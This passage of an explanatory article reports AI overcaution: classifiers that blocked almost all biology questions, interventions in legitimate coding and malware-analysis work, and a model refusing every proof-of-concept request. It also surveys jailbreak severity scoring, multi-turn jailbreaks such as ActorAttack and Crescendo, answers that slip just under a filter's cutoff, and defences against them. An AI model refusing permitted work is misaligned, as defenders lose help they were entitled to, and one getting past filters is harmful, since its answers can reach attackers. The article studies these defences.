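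Anthropic later reduced the margin in biology and then in cybersecurity. At launch, the classifiers had blocked almost all biology questions, partly because harmful and useful research can require the same steps. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it on new data, and reported in August 2026 that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model.

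If the new classifier catches harmful requests as well as the old one did, most of the original fallbacks happened because the old classifier was unfinished, not because permitted and forbidden requests unavoidably overlap. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but gives no error rate.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic made the boundary easier to defend partly by moving it. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, says that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from a new policy that lets Fable 5.1 look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. In Franco's jailbreak tests, attempts to obtain exploits from Fable 5.1 still never succeeded.

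The over-refusals also had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the September changes as a response to this kind of criticism.

### Why the same output can become less dangerous

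After the recall, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from 0 for findings that are merely informational to 4 for critical ones. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores add up to the initial level:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
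- breadth, or how many different attacks the same technique helps with
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy to use it is. Reviewers may raise the final level, for instance if a jailbreak exposes a severe new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. Ease of weaponisation resembles remaining work, but it covers the skill needed to use the jailbreak. The capability score covers how much the output helps someone who already knows about cybersecurity.

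In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same discovery is severe in December 2021 but scores zero today, because public scanners have caught up.

The work that a model's answer saves an attacker can shrink even though the edit distance between that answer and a permitted one stays the same. Suppose that finding a flaw once took 200 hours by hand and now takes a scanner one minute. A model that supplies the answer instantly used to save the attacker 200 hours and now saves one minute. Neither text has changed, and the work that remains after the answer may not have changed much either.

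The boundary in Anthropic's policy can move for the same reason. Finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it and low-risk if they can. A request can therefore change category when another company releases a better model, even if its wording stays the same. A classifier trained on last year's examples couldn't detect this change from the text, so its developer has to keep testing other models and retraining the classifier. A distance measured perfectly at launch could also soon be out of date.

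One weakness of this approach is that each company can point to the others' models to show that its own jailbreak adds little, even if attackers only recently gained the ability from those models. Anthropic also drafted the scale after a dispute in which it had argued that a jailbreak added nothing new. If its tests were right, Amazon's finding would probably score zero. These are reasons for people outside the companies to examine the rule, though they don't make it wrong.

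### Making exceptions for people

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework. The released model refused every request for a proof of concept in CyberDualEval. The benchmark tested how the safeguards behaved, so it can't establish whether OpenAI had a written rule against all proofs of concept, but the effect on defenders was the same with or without one.

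OpenAI also sets different boundaries for different users. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk and have it refuse a wider range of their dual-use requests. Most users then don't face the strictest boundary. But the system may flag people whose legitimate work looks suspicious, and attackers it hasn't flagged still get the ordinary boundary.

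Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its safeguards may also mistakenly slow or stop other users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, users may have to review a flagged action, but a flagged task run through the API stops. The company also admitted that its limits would prevent some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses.

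Verified access loosens the boundary for people who have proved who they are. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Applicants describe their work, prove their identity and confirm that they have certain security controls. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level, Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and the US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access.

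Verifying users is one of the few responses that work when the edit distance is zero, because the developer can answer a hired tester and still refuse a criminal who sends the same request. But verification can't show what an approved user will do with the output, and a criminal could steal an approved account. Anthropic therefore retains data by default to detect misuse and is phasing in stronger login requirements.

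The burden falls on people who can't or don't want to go through the approval process. Anthropic may reject organisations whose identity it can't confirm or whose main business isn't defence. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Decisions normally take up to seven business days, which is a long time for someone responding to an attack. Users without approval may still have malware analysis interrupted, even though Anthropic classed taking malware apart as benign when describing Fable 5's safeguards.

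### Giving part of the answer

With a safe completion, the model answers as far as the policy permits and leaves out the forbidden detail. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes the training as penalising outputs that break the policy and rewarding helpfulness within it. OpenAI, which introduced the method, says Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

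A safe completion is usually closer to the forbidden output than a refusal is, because it covers the same subject and may share much of the wording. The developer accepts the smaller edit distance and relies on the work left to the user to keep the answer safe. For example, a homework tutor can usefully withhold the thousandth digit of pi, but not the product of 17 and 3, which a student can easily calculate.

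When turning a proof of concept into an exploit takes months of expert work, a general explanation of the flaw might be both useful and safe. But when it takes only a changed file path, leaving out the path achieves little. Safe completions therefore reduce refusals most when the permitted part of an answer leaves most of the work undone.

### Steering answers away from the filter's cutoff

Partial answers can also be hard for a filter to classify. Ball and Haupt argue that developers often train models to avoid triggering the filter, which can produce answers that score just below its cutoff. Small scoring errors then cause the filter to block harmless answers and let harmful ones through. Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for answers that the filter can classify with confidence.

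Let t be the filter's estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe. The filter blocks answers at or above 0.5. During training, an answer earns

R = u + |t − 0.5|,

where u is another model's rating of its usefulness. An answer with t = 0.49 gains only 0.01 from the second term, while answers with t = 0.05 and t = 0.95 both gain 0.45. The reward even encourages some clearly unsafe answers, on the theory that the filter will catch them.

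As an answer's unsafety score rises, the value of blocking it rises and the value of showing it falls. The best cutoff is where the two values are equal. A system that always takes the better option therefore gets its lowest value at the cutoff, and its value never falls as the score moves away in either direction.

Ball and Haupt trained four small models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then rated the harmfulness of the answers that got past the filter. Blocked answers counted as harmless.

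| Model | Harm score before | Harm score after | Jailbreak answers with t below 0.1 or above 0.9, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 80% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 87% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 92% | 100% |

Harm fell for every model, and helpfulness did not fall significantly for any. But a comparison with models trained on usefulness alone gave mixed results, so the second term may not account for all of the improvement. Training on the second term alone also reduced harm in all four models. The three larger ones stayed about as helpful as before, but the smallest learned to refuse nearly everything.

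Distance from the cutoff helped only if the filter was right. In another version, the researchers rewarded clearly unsafe answers to prompts that a classifier had judged unsafe. The 14B model's harm score rose from 0.14 to 0.27, because the answers became more explicit and the filter still missed some. Weaker filters also caused problems. With one, harm fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but the helpfulness score dropped from 2.99 to 2.10.

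The experiment supports the idea that larger classifier margins make a filtered system easier to defend, at least with a good filter. It provides little evidence about edit distance, because the researchers did not measure how far the answers were from permitted or forbidden ones. A one-word change could still move an answer with a large margin across the policy's boundary.

### Separating requests inside the model

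In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked on the model's internal representations, instead of a filter's score, to defend against jailbreaks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Existing defences reduced these jailbreaks but also made models refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as how a drug harms the body. The researchers found that the models' representations of such questions were mixed with those of harmful ones.

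Their method erases the representations of harmful exchanges, preserves those of safe ones, and adds a penalty to keep the two kinds apart. Because the erasing step mostly turns harmful exchanges into refusals, the penalty compares refusals with harmless answers on sensitive subjects. It is the average of

max(0, cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two representations. The penalty disappears when the angle reaches 90 degrees, which corresponds to an embedding distance of 1.

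X-Boundary reduced the success rate of ActorAttack, one type of attack, against Llama 3 8B from 58.5% to 16.5%. Circuit breaking, an older defence with no separation penalty, also reduced it to 16.5%, but caused more over-refusals, averaging 34.8% over four tests compared with 14.8% for X-Boundary.

Lu and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time to Qwen2.5 7B. The last column averages the same four tests of harmless prompts.

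| Training | ActorAttack success | RedQueen success | Crescendo success | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62.0% | 8.2% |
| Defence against single-turn attacks | 63.0% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 12.4% |
| Adding multi-turn attacks | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 31.0% |
| Adding harmless answers on sensitive subjects | 15.5% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Adding the separation penalty | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16.0% | 11.9% |

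Training against multi-turn attacks did the most to protect this model from ActorAttack, but it also more than doubled over-refusals. Adding the separation penalty then cut over-refusal by 7.5 points, though it did not lower the success rate of any attack. The penalty increased the distance between the model's representations of harmless and harmful texts, but not between the texts themselves. A developer can therefore reduce some of the over-refusal that comes with a narrow gap without widening the gap.
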